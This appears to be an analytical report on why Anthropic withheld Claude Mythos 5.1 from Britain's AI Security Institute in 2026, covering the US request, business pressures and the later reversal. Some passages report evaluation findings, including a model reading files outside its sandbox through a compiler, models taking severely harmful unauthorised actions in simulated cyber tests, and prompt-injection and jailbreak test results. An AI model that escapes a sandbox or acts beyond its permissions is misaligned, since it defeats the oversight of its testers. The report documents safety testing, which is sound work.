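A passage in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) later drew attention. As Stan quotes it, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", but that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones, "as quickly as possible".

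Anthropic gave no date for the first foreign customers. Jones reports that Anthropic said it had already developed part of the arrangement, its Life Sciences Verification Program, in partnership with the US government and enrolled the first participants.

Some press accounts changed the meaning of the passage. Jones writes that Mythos 5.1 went only to "US vetting organisations", which suggests that American testing bodies received it instead of AISI. Anthropic meant American organisations that it had vetted, which could include a biology company. Kelly, writing on 9 September, limits access to members of Project Glasswing, the group through which Anthropic first shared its Mythos models with people who defend important software. That is too narrow, because the separate life sciences scheme also gave access.

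Kelly, Ticong and Ruberry all write that Anthropic "declined" to let AISI test the model, which implies that AISI asked and Anthropic refused. That may well have happened, since the Financial Times' sources described a decision that caused concern inside the institute. But the firmest evidence is the later acknowledgement by AISI's director, which shows only that the institute did not have access. Jones's headline, that Anthropic "did not submit" the model, is therefore safer. Jones and Kelly both write that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out.

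### Who tested the model instead

Anthropic ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, but it also brought in outside testers. Anthropic writes in the system card that their findings contribute to its decisions about launching a model. A tester that Anthropic leaves out therefore loses both an early look at the model and some influence over its launch.

| Outside testers | Version they used | What they examined |
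|---|---|---|
| METR | Mythos 5.1 | Ability to automate AI research |
| Biology and chemistry experts | Mostly an early version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards | Help with biological and chemical weapons |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | Safeguards against hacking |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Safeguards against hacking |
| Gray Swan | Fable 5.1 | Safeguards against hacking, and resistance to hidden instructions |

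10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask about 100 harmful topics and 100 that have both good and bad uses, and got useful answers to only two of the 200 questions.

The three firms that looked at hacking all worked on Fable 5.1, whose filters hide most of the model's hacking ability. The published figures for Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off come from Anthropic's own tests. AISI usually measures this ability, so its absence left a gap, unless CAISI filled it without publishing results.

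AISI did contribute indirectly to one of the tests, through past work that Anthropic could use without giving the institute Fable 5.1. Gray Swan built a benchmark with AISI, CAISI and several developers to test whether attackers can hijack a model by hiding instructions in material it reads. It contains 1,804 attacks that people devised in public competitions. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 6.5% against Fable 5.

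The system card also contains a good argument for more outside testing. Anthropic notes that outside evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught the recent incidents in which its models misbehaved during cyber tests. Outside evaluators also caught a milder case involving Fable 5.1 that Anthropic's own tests had missed. One partner let the model send code to a compiler outside its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it), and in one of thousands of trials the model used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to see. The partner then searched its records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, which seems fair, since the model hid nothing and altered nothing outside the test.

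AISI had discovered the worst of these incidents in July. Ticong reports that when Anthropic later ran simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. These figures are not comparable with AISI's results for Astra because the two simulations differed. If AISI had tested both models, the public might have had a fair comparison.

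### OpenAI's submission of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's conduct is easier to establish because AISI has confirmed testing Astra before release. OpenAI also published the unflattering results. If OpenAI had already received the White House request, it could have used that as an excuse to avoid these results, but it did not.

This does not show that OpenAI ignored the White House, since US agencies may have tested Astra first. It also does not show what OpenAI did next. According to Politico, Anthropic had apparently agreed to the request so far, but Stan relays no such judgement about OpenAI, whose answer remains unknown.

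It is even harder to tell what happened with the models launched on 22 September. Kelly counts their launch as Anthropic's second refusal and writes that AISI "won't be granted access" to the new models from either company. Only his headline, which says the companies "could withhold" them, fits a report of a request.

If the companies complied, AISI might have received Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna after a quick American review, or might not have received them at all. It is unclear whether the White House considered all three to be frontier models. In June, Anthropic described its Opus model at the time as its next most capable after Fable 5, so officials may have cared less about Opus 5.5 than about a new Mythos.

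### Why Anthropic may have left AISI out

AISI was still testing Mythos 5 in late July, but a few weeks later Anthropic released its successor without AISI's involvement. There are three plausible explanations: Anthropic was following a specific request from the White House, a release limited to Americans had excluded AISI, or Anthropic had become more cautious after its troubles over the summer.

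#### A release limited to Americans

Anthropic's announcement supports this explanation, since it describes a model that no foreign organisation could yet use directly. The limit probably came from the government. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June, it offered the model to "a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers" in collaboration with the US government, and did not describe them as American. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that when the government let Mythos 5 return on 26 June, all the approved users were from the United States.

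However, AISI had tested Mythos 5 in July despite a similar limit. By early that month, before the test, Anthropic was already saying that it was coordinating with the government to widen access to Mythos, according to Chatham House, much as it would say in September. Anthropic must have been treating government testers separately from customers, as it more or less has to, because pre-release testing happens before there are any customers.

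This explanation could still hold if the government's control over customers had grown to cover testers. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, describes new steps to decide which "companies and entities" could have the latest models, a phrase broad enough to include a British institute. In that case, the administration would have set the limit and Anthropic would have been following a general instruction rather than one that named AISI, though the difference would have mattered little to Britain in practice.

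#### A specific request

A request from the White House would explain why AISI lost the access it had in July. The main weakness of this explanation is that the date of the request is unknown, and Mythos 5.1 came out 23 days before Politico published its story. If ONCD first approached the companies in mid-September, Anthropic had some other reason for what it did on 1 September.

The testing schedule suggests that any request came earlier than that. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before release, so its work must have begun by about 18 August. Anthropic was presumably arranging outside tests in the first half of that month. If it normally gave AISI access at around the same time as METR, it had probably decided by then, or soon afterwards, to leave the institute out.

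The administration was discussing its voluntary testing framework with the companies in those same weeks, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised it in August. Officials could easily have raised the subject of foreign testers then, though no one has reported that they did.

But an early request would make OpenAI's behaviour harder to explain, unless US agencies finished with Astra in time for AISI to test it too.

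#### Caution after the summer

Caution would help explain why the two companies acted differently. The government had treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI in June, which gave Anthropic a political reason to avoid upsetting Washington. Anthropic also had a technical reason to be careful with AISI, because Mythos 5 had taken most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's July tests.

The system card provides some evidence for the technical reason. Anthropic writes that it is "hardening the security requirements for external testing" as its models become more capable, and that outsiders must now run their evaluations with its blocking filters on. AISI had tested Mythos 5 with the hacking filters off. Testing Mythos 5.1 with them on would have shown AISI little about what the model could do. Anthropic and AISI might have failed to agree on terms even without White House involvement.

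This is probably not the whole explanation. The rule appears in a passage about attacks with hidden instructions, and Anthropic did not apply it to everyone, since the biology and chemistry experts mostly used a version without safeguards. Three outside firms also attacked the filters on Fable 5.1 despite Anthropic's pause in some external cyber evaluations. Anthropic could have offered AISI the same filtered version on the same terms, but it is unclear whether it did.

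The most likely explanation is that Anthropic was cautious about following the government's wishes. US officials probably let the companies know in August, in some form, that they wanted to see new models before foreign testers did. Anthropic, which had suffered more over the summer, then applied this strictly, while OpenAI either had already had Astra reviewed in the US or felt less bound. The best test of this account is the date of ONCD's request, because much of the account would be ruled out if ONCD first made the request after 1 September.

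### The companies' silence

Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, according to Stan. Kelly asked both companies to confirm the report and had received no reply when ITPro published his article. Jones had contacted Anthropic about Mythos 5.1 two weeks earlier but published no response.

Both companies had been much more open in June. Anthropic published its objections to the export order. When the government let some organisations have Mythos 5 back, Anthropic said it was "pleased to see this progress" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI publicly criticised the restrictions on GPT-5.6. So neither company had a general rule against discussing its dealings with the White House.

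The difference may be that the June measures affected customers, who needed to know why they could not use a product. The companies could comply with the September request, which affected one testing body, without any customer noticing. They had also gone along with keeping the August framework private, and may have thought the same discretion applied here. Their silence is poor evidence of whether they supported or resented the request.

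Anthropic did not tell Britain whether AISI would get Mythos 5.1 later. If it planned to give the institute the model after the US review, it could have said so.

That same week, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei raised the question of shared testing standards at the United Nations. Shared standards are compatible with US-first review, since two governments can run the same tests one after the other. But they are of limited use to a government whose testers cannot get access to the model, and neither company addressed that problem when reporters asked about AISI.

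### The first British responses

In the British government's first public response, the Cabinet Office said that AISI was still collaborating with Anthropic. This was probably true, since Ticong reports that a separate Anthropic review of AISI's transcripts was still pending on 10 September, so the two organisations evidently still had work to finish on the July incident. But the Cabinet Office did not claim that AISI had Mythos 5.1 or expected to get it.

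Officials seem to have been less relaxed in private. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Anthropic's decision had caused concern in Whitehall as well as at the institute. Kelly mentions fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers, but the word does not fit very well, because Anthropic was selling Fable 5.1 abroad and AISI does not compete with any American company. Ruberry reports a more precise fear, that Washington alone would carry out reviews.

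Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, was more direct than the Cabinet Office. By 25 September he had publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked Mythos 5.1. This matters because the original story relied on unnamed sources. He also mentioned Astra, making clear that at least one leading American developer was still giving AISI new models before release.

After the British official's comment to Bloomberg that day, Britain had confirmed both the missing model and the request. OpenAI and Anthropic were still declining to discuss either.

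## What each company stood to lose in Washington and in London

In September 2026 both companies had more to lose in Washington than in London, and Anthropic was more exposed than OpenAI. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, an export order had taken its newest models off the market for 19 days that summer, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. These facts are documented, but it is an inference that they influenced Anthropic's decision about AISI, because neither company has explained its conduct.

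The table gives the position in September, before several of the later filings and lawsuits.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Federal contracts | Blacklisting by the Pentagon, with two court cases | Pentagon supplier on good terms with the administration |
| Foreign sales | Needed US cooperation to offer Mythos 5.1 abroad | Had accepted US limits on one launch |
| Lawsuits and regulators | Pentagon cases, a copyright settlement, a federal consumer inquiry | Lawsuit by Florida, private lawsuits, the same federal inquiry |
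| Share listing | Draft prospectus under review since June | Reported to be preparing one |
| Britain | Growing London office, work on GOV.UK | London office, data-centre project on hold |
| Reputation for safety | Central to its identity, and under attack | Also under attack, but AISI had tested its latest model |

### Federal contracts and the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Talks about how the military could use Claude later failed, and in February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* quotes his promise that the government would "not do business with them again". On 4 March Anthropic received a letter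 confirming that the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk, according to a statement by Dario Amodei reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*.

The contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size, and the designation did more damage because it affected other customers. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, which says the designation has cost it billions of dollars, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other companies' models, Fortune (2026) reports, citing the department's figure.

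Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's wider order to contractors. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates her ruling to 27 August, a few days before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. On 25 September, the day after Politico reported the White House request, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That decision kept in place the limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

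Anthropic had just won in one court and was waiting for the other to rule when it left AISI out of the Mythos 5.1 launch, so it wasn't reacting to the defeat of 25 September. It still had reasons to want better relations with the administration. Cooperating with ONCD wouldn't help it in court, but the Pentagon could withdraw its designation or settle. Even in March, while promising to sue, Amodei had apologised for a leaked memo and said talks were continuing.

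OpenAI gained from the dispute. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* describes the administration switching to OpenAI when it stopped working with Anthropic. OpenAI already had its own Pentagon contract from June 2025, worth up to $200 million. It also had political ties that Anthropic lacked. Sam Altman appeared with Trump at the White House in January 2025 to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife later gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political group.

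These ties could have affected OpenAI's answer in either direction. A company on good terms with the White House can disagree with it about one British testing body without much fear of an export order. But OpenAI also had military business to protect, and it had seen how quickly Anthropic lost the same business. No source reports that anyone mentioned federal contracts when ONCD made its request to either company.

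### Selling abroad after the June order

The cost of the June shutdown to Anthropic is hard to estimate. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the order, so there was no established level of sales to compare with. The Weiss Ratings investment newsletter *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* points out that the available revenue figures were about two and a half months apart, too far apart to isolate the effect of a 19-day interruption.

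*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. That implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $127 million a day. Anthropic kept selling its older models throughout the shutdown. If Fable 5 would have added 10% to its sales (an illustrative figure), 19 days without it cost roughly $240 million. The true loss may be well below that, since many customers could have used Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

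The direct cost of the order was probably small next to the billions that Anthropic attributes to the Pentagon designation. The order did more lasting harm by showing customers that the product could disappear within hours. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune that there was clearly "regulatory risk" in relying on the product.

After the order ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating foreign access to Mythos 5 with the US government, as it later did for Mythos 5.1. A British bank that wanted to use Mythos 5.1 was therefore waiting for the US government, which also wanted AISI to wait.

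The most direct link between the request and Anthropic's revenue is that defying ONCD over one tester might have delayed access for many paying customers. The request and the dependence on US cooperation are both documented, but nobody has reported that an official connected them.

OpenAI was in a similar but milder position. It had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and its Daybreak partners reportedly needed government approval, as Anthropic's Glasswing partners did. But the government isn't known to have forced OpenAI to withdraw a product that customers were already using, so OpenAI's managers, unlike Anthropic's after June, had to guess how such an order would affect their business.

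### The planned share listings

Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for an initial public offering to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said Anthropic could be one of three American companies to list that year at a value above $1 trillion, which no American company had ever done on a US exchange. The export order came 11 days after the draft. Semafor said it is hard to sell shares at close to that valuation when a key product is off the market.

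FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, estimated that the order cut Anthropic's chance of listing by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. It expected the delay to come more from paperwork than from nervous investors. Anthropic would have had to describe an active order against its main product in the prospectus, and the SEC might have asked for another round of changes. This is one group's judgement, but the explanation is plausible. A new order in September would have caused more difficulty because, by August, the listing was expected as soon as October, which would have left very little time to revise the prospectus.

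The timetable for the listing alone made a public fight unattractive. There is no evidence that anyone in the administration threatened the listing or that the SEC treated Anthropic unusually.

Anthropic's prospectus became public only after the September dispute. Reuters had seen a version by 2 October, and the company publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. It is still useful evidence about September, because the company's lawyers must have been working on the risk section around then. According to the Reuters story carried by Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the prospectus describes Trump's ban, the Pentagon designation and the June order. Anthropic warned investors that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the ban and the designation, and that the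 government could again impose export restrictions like those of June.

Most of the warnings about government in Anthropic's prospectus describe things the government had already done to the company that year, which makes them more informative than most warnings of this kind. *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) notes that companies routinely warn investors about changes in government policy. Companies list every risk they can in a prospectus partly so that shareholders cannot later sue over an omission. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a warning that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts.

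On foreign access, Anthropic focused on China. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports a warning that new US rules could stop the company from serving customers linked to China or require technical controls on who uses its models. The Reuters account does not mention the September request about AISI. The omission isn't surprising, since Anthropic lost no customers over the request and investors would hardly have cared about it by itself.

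Anthropic could have survived a postponed listing. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, with positive cash flow in the first half of the year. Its founders were due to hold a special class of share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside investors could not easily have punished them for a principled refusal. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, so its directors could probably have defended either answer to the White House. However, Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which gives it a strong interest in being able to raise money cheaply.

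Anthropic set its IPO price range on 10 November, at $70 to $78 a share. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, notes that the valuation was well below the $2 trillion some people had suggested weeks earlier. AI shares were falling generally at the time, so the gap is weak evidence of what investors thought of Anthropic's relations with Washington.

OpenAI also planned to go public. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the company was preparing for an initial public offering that could value it at up to $1 trillion, and that it might file in the second half of 2026. OpenAI would have to make the same kinds of disclosure about government action, but in September it had less past trouble with the government to disclose than Anthropic did.

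Anthropic's pending listing might also help explain its silence. US law limits how a company can promote itself while it is registering shares, and lawyers often advise clients to say as little as possible. This can be only part of the reason, because Anthropic had already submitted its draft when it published long, critical statements about the June order.

### Regulators and other lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating both companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the inquiry began in the summer, although the commission did not confirm the subpoenas until mid-October. The commission reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The companies may therefore have known about the inquiry in September, before the public did.

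An investigation like this could make a company more eager to please Washington. It could equally make the company reluctant to drop an independent tester, because an investigator looking into safeguards might ask why. Nothing published shows that either company considered the inquiry when deciding what to give AISI.

OpenAI's other legal problems came mainly from the states. Florida sued it in June, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. It also faced more than a dozen private lawsuits.

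State attorneys general don't answer to the White House, so OpenAI could not have ended these cases by complying with ONCD. Its history with AISI might have helped in court as evidence that it accepts outside scrutiny, but only to a limited extent. AISI tests for hacking, biological misuse and unauthorised conduct, while the states are complaining about what ChatGPT says to vulnerable people.

Anthropic had one large private case connected to its listing: Bartz, a copyright lawsuit by authors, which it had settled. AllMind reports that Anthropic made a first payment of $450 million on 19 August. The next payment was due in September 2027, or 30 days after a qualifying funding event if that came sooner. The case gave Anthropic no reason to comply with the request or to refuse it.

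### Business and investment in Britain

Britain had little to threaten either company with because it was courting both. The 2025 memoranda make clear that it wanted their offices, data centres and help with public services.

British officials had courted Anthropic more warmly during its dispute with the Pentagon. The Financial Times reported in April 2026 that they hoped to persuade the company to expand in London, possibly with a second share listing there. That month Anthropic announced a larger London office, with room for about 800 people. It was also helping to build the GOV.UK assistant. The government could in theory have slowed that project in protest over Mythos 5.1, but this would have delayed the government's own service and barely affected a company valued at around $1 trillion.

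OpenAI opened its first office outside the United States in London in 2023. In September 2025 it announced Stargate UK, a project with the chipmaker Nvidia and the British company Nscale to run its models in British data centres. OpenAI expected to use up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. In April 2026 it put the project on hold, citing energy costs and regulation. If the project was still on hold in September, OpenAI had little under construction in Britain that ministers could obstruct, and ministers wanted to revive the project.

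Britain could legislate, and the September news made that somewhat more likely. Jones reports that a private member's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain was due before parliament on 8 September. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed it and the campaign group ControlAI drafted it. Bills of this kind rarely become law without government support. The same month another Labour politician, Darren Jones, called for a treaty on superintelligence in a letter to Andy Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Neither proposal was a response to the missing model. But legislators will accept a voluntary system only while companies take part in it, and Anthropic had just given supporters of compulsory testing a good example.

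Financial regulators were another British audience for AISI's tests. The first Claude Mythos had led to crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers, who feared attacks on the financial system. An AISI test of Mythos 5.1 could have told the Bank of England and British banks how much worse the threat had become. Anthropic wanted institutions like these as Mythos customers, so it had some commercial interest in AISI being able to reassure them.

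### Reputation for safety

Anthropic has more to lose than OpenAI when people doubt its commitment to safety, because that commitment is a large part of why people work there and customers choose it. Semafor noted in June that most of the company's fights with the administration had improved its standing with the engineers it wanted to recruit. Anthropic lost federal business when it refused to supply autonomous weapons, but the refusal made it look principled, while withholding a model from a safety institute made it look unprincipled.

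The story also broke just after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic, publicly warning, "Neither company is acting with responsibility." He accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research (work on giving AI systems the values and intentions people want them to have), replied that he believed the company was trying its best. But he also put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within ten years at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

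Neither man mentions AISI in his quoted remarks, but Anthropic usually answers such warnings by saying that it tests its models carefully and lets outsiders check. That answer was weaker in a week when newspapers were reporting that AISI had not received the company's most capable model.

The State of AI, a commentary site, argued that Coxon and Hubinger had left Anthropic with an awkward choice in its prospectus. Describing the danger as its staff did would give lawyers and hostile senators material to use against it, while playing the danger down would mean that its head of alignment research was publicly contradicting the filing. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company shared the concern. Mowshowitz still thought the document played down both the danger and the company's willingness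 to pay for safety.

Coxon's criticism applied equally to OpenAI, but the AISI story made OpenAI look fairly good because it had given AISI its most capable model and published unflattering results. This gave OpenAI a rare advantage over Anthropic on safety, which it would have lost by withholding its next model.

### Four possible answers to the request

Either company could have complied publicly, complied privately, refused, or asked the White House to let both governments test at the same time. The losses below are estimates based on how each government had behaved up to September.

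| Answer | Likely cost in Washington | Likely cost in London |
|---|---|---|
| Comply and say so | Small | Moderate, since AISI waits but knows why |
| Comply silently | Smallest | Moderate at first, then larger when the press finds out |
| Refuse | Largest, with some risk of a formal order | None |
| Ask for testing by both at once | Small if asked in private | Small if Washington agrees |

**Complying openly** would have meant adding a sentence to the launch announcement saying that, at the request of US agencies, AISI would get the model after they had tested it. The administration might have disliked the publicity, as it preferred to keep its August framework private. But a senior official was willing to defend the policy to Politico, so the administration can't have found the request very embarrassing. British officials would still have been unhappy, but they would have known to complain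 to Washington, and the company would have met its Seoul commitment to explain such changes.

Anthropic seems to have **complied silently**, if the request had reached it by 1 September. Doing so protected the company in Washington, and in London for about a week, until the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. For the next fortnight Anthropic alone took the blame for a decision that may have been largely the White House's. Critics could reasonably treat the decision as Anthropic's own, because the company had given no other explanation.

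Refusing would have pleased London but brought the company no other benefit. Officials in Washington might not have retaliated, but the loss would have been very large if they had. To use invented percentages, suppose refusal raised the chance of another June-style order by 5 percentage points, and such an order would take 2% off the value of a $1 trillion company. The expected loss would be $1 billion. Halving both percentages still gives $250 million, far more than Britain could offer in return.

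Anthropic had some legal protection against retaliation after Judge Lin's ruling in August. The appeals court weakened that protection on 25 September by rejecting the company's claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against it. Even a court victory months later would not have saved an October listing. Because of its ties to the administration, OpenAI was less likely to face an order, but it had more federal work to lose.

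Asking for simultaneous testing was the best opening move for both companies. The American and British institutes had tested models together in 2024, so there was a precedent. Simultaneous testing would not have fully met the White House's stated aim of securing US systems before partners received a model, but a company could have offered a compromise. Anthropic, for instance, could have let AISI attack the filters on Fable 5.1 before launch while US agencies examined the hacking abilities of Mythos 5.1. That would have exposed almost nothing, because Fable 5.1 was about to go on sale worldwide.

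If the White House had refused a request for better terms, the company could still have complied and said so. The main objection is that asking takes time, and both companies were about to launch. Officials might also have seen any counter-proposal from Anthropic as resistance, as some apparently did in June when it questioned their evidence. Neither company is known to have asked for better terms, but such a conversation would have been private, and Anthropic's statement that it was working with the government to widen access is consistent with one.

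### The case that the companies wanted the same thing

All of this assumes the companies would have given AISI their models if Washington had not interfered, but they may have had their own reasons to let the United States go first.

Anthropic had helped shape the policy. It said in its statement of 30 June that it had spent ten weeks working with the government on the approach behind Trump's executive order, and it named ONCD first among the offices involved. It then promised US agencies early access, staff and computing power. A company that invests this much in one government's testing may sincerely prefer that government to go first. Anthropic would also gain if the result was a predictable process, because an unpredictable one hurt it in June.

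Withholding the model may also have spared Anthropic embarrassment. AISI's July tests had led to the worst publicity any Claude model had received for its conduct, and AISI later published a public warning about Astra. A similar warning about Mythos 5.1 would have appeared a few weeks before investors were due to value the company. For OpenAI, the argument is mostly that dealing with one official tester before launch is easier than dealing with two. The company had already said that it wanted the federal government to lead the testing of advanced models.

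The case that Anthropic wanted to avoid bad news is weaker than it looks. If it had, it would hardly have let METR and several security firms test the new models, or published the incident in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox. AISI had also found flaws in Anthropic's filters that the company was glad to fix before criminals found them. Leaving AISI out also brought Anthropic a different kind of bad publicity in the same sensitive weeks. The case is weaker still for OpenAI, which submitted Astra and had complained in June that limits on GPT-5.6 kept its best tools from "global partners".

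Both explanations can be partly true. Anthropic may have had reasons to skip AISI that were too weak on their own but sufficient when combined with a request from the White House. In that case the pressure from Washington was real, but it did not have to be very strong. The companies' behaviour once the request was gone is better evidence of what they wanted than anything they did in September.

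## The October reversal and the access that followed

On 11 October 2026 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request about AISI. Four weeks later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, and AISI had already tested a version of it. So AISI regained early access to at least one leading model, but neither government appears to have published the terms.

### The Telegraph's report and what confirms it

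Reuters, in a story carried by The Straits Times, reported that developers could now give Britain early access to models for safety testing "without running afoul" of the administration. Butcher, citing the Telegraph, writes that the access covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. According to a summary in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), the Telegraph considered the original request a serious blow to Andy Burnham's hopes of making Britain a leader in AI regulation.

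All three accounts depend on the Telegraph, so they count as one source. Reuters asked Trump's representatives and both companies for comment and got no immediate response.

Secondhand reports are also imprecise about what happened in September. Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, although every account from the time describes a request. Kommersant dates the request to late September and says that Anthropic then restricted access to Mythos 5.1. That order is impossible because Anthropic had already released the model on 1 September without giving it to AISI.

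The closest thing to official confirmation came the next day, when the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The announcement doesn't name any model or company, but it probably refers to access that Washington had been holding up. "Latest generation" could also include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, but these had been on the market for nearly three weeks, and Britain would hardly have needed to work with the US government to test products that anyone could buy.

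No comparable statement from the American side is known. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, a commentary published on 17 November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) treat the reversal as settled and say that access returned after 17 days. They too cite the Telegraph. The 17 days run from Politico's story to the Telegraph's, so the policy itself may have lasted longer. If the request had already reached Anthropic by 1 September, it was in force for about 40 days.

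### What was reversed

The Telegraph's story could describe either of two changes. Washington may have ended US-first review altogether, in which case a company could give AISI a model that no US agency had seen. Or it may still expect to test every new model, but no longer mind if AISI starts at the same time.

A third, weaker possibility is that AISI may get models before release, but only after the Americans have finished with them. Reuters' phrase "early access" fits all three.

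Whether the weaker version would be a reversal depends on which account of the September request is right. If AISI only had to wait for the US tests, as Politico reported, a company with enough time could already have given it a model before launch, so the administration changed something only if it stopped requiring the US tests to come first. If the request ruled out all sharing before release, as Reuters reported, withdrawing it would help Britain even if US agencies still tested first.

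Politico's version is probably more accurate, which makes it more likely that the administration also dropped the sequence, or at least stopped insisting on it. The Cabinet Office's reference to work with the US government suggests that Washington remained involved, and Anthropic had promised US agencies early access in June. Simultaneous testing by both governments would best fit this evidence. But the evidence directly supports only the claim that AISI may test models before release, and no published account settles whether the Americans must finish first.

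Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. If US agencies took the full 30 days in Trump's June order, they would have needed the model by 10 October to finish by launch, and earlier to leave AISI any time afterwards. That is possible, but a shorter American review, or one that overlapped with AISI's, seems more likely.

### Why the administration may have changed course

Narayan's lobbying is the only cause the Telegraph's account gives for the reversal, and the reports relaying that account say only that the reversal came after he lobbied. They do not say what he offered or which American official made the decision. The story also appeared the day before he gave a major speech, when British officials had an obvious reason to credit him. Lobbying is still a plausible explanation, because it matches the government's reference to work with Washington and because the request was easy to withdraw,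 since no law required it.

Two American developments came shortly before the reversal. On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Butcher describes as self-regulation. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reuters interpreted the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work and noted that Trump's opposition to binding safety requirements appeared to be shifting.

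That interpretation is reasonable for the reporting rule but less so for the reversal. The government's September request restricted what companies could do with their models, so lifting it gives them more freedom. An administration that wanted developers to police themselves could have lifted it for that reason alone. Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant, which does little to suggest that he had become more enthusiastic about foreign testers.

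The reporting rule could have made British testing easier for US officials to accept, because they would expect the developer to tell them about another accident like the one in July. No source reports that anyone in Washington reasoned this way.

AISI had meanwhile addressed some of the strongest reasons for withholding models from it. After the July incident it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that AISI was resuming most of its work that week. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. The announcement came ten days before the Telegraph's story and gave any American official worried about careless testing in Britain less reason for concern,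 though again nothing public connects the two.

The pause also reduced what AISI lost in September. Even if Anthropic had supplied Mythos 5.1 before launch, the institute could not have run its riskiest cyber tests on it until about the end of the month. It could still have run other tests, presumably including the simulated attacks it put GPT-6 Astra through during the same pause.

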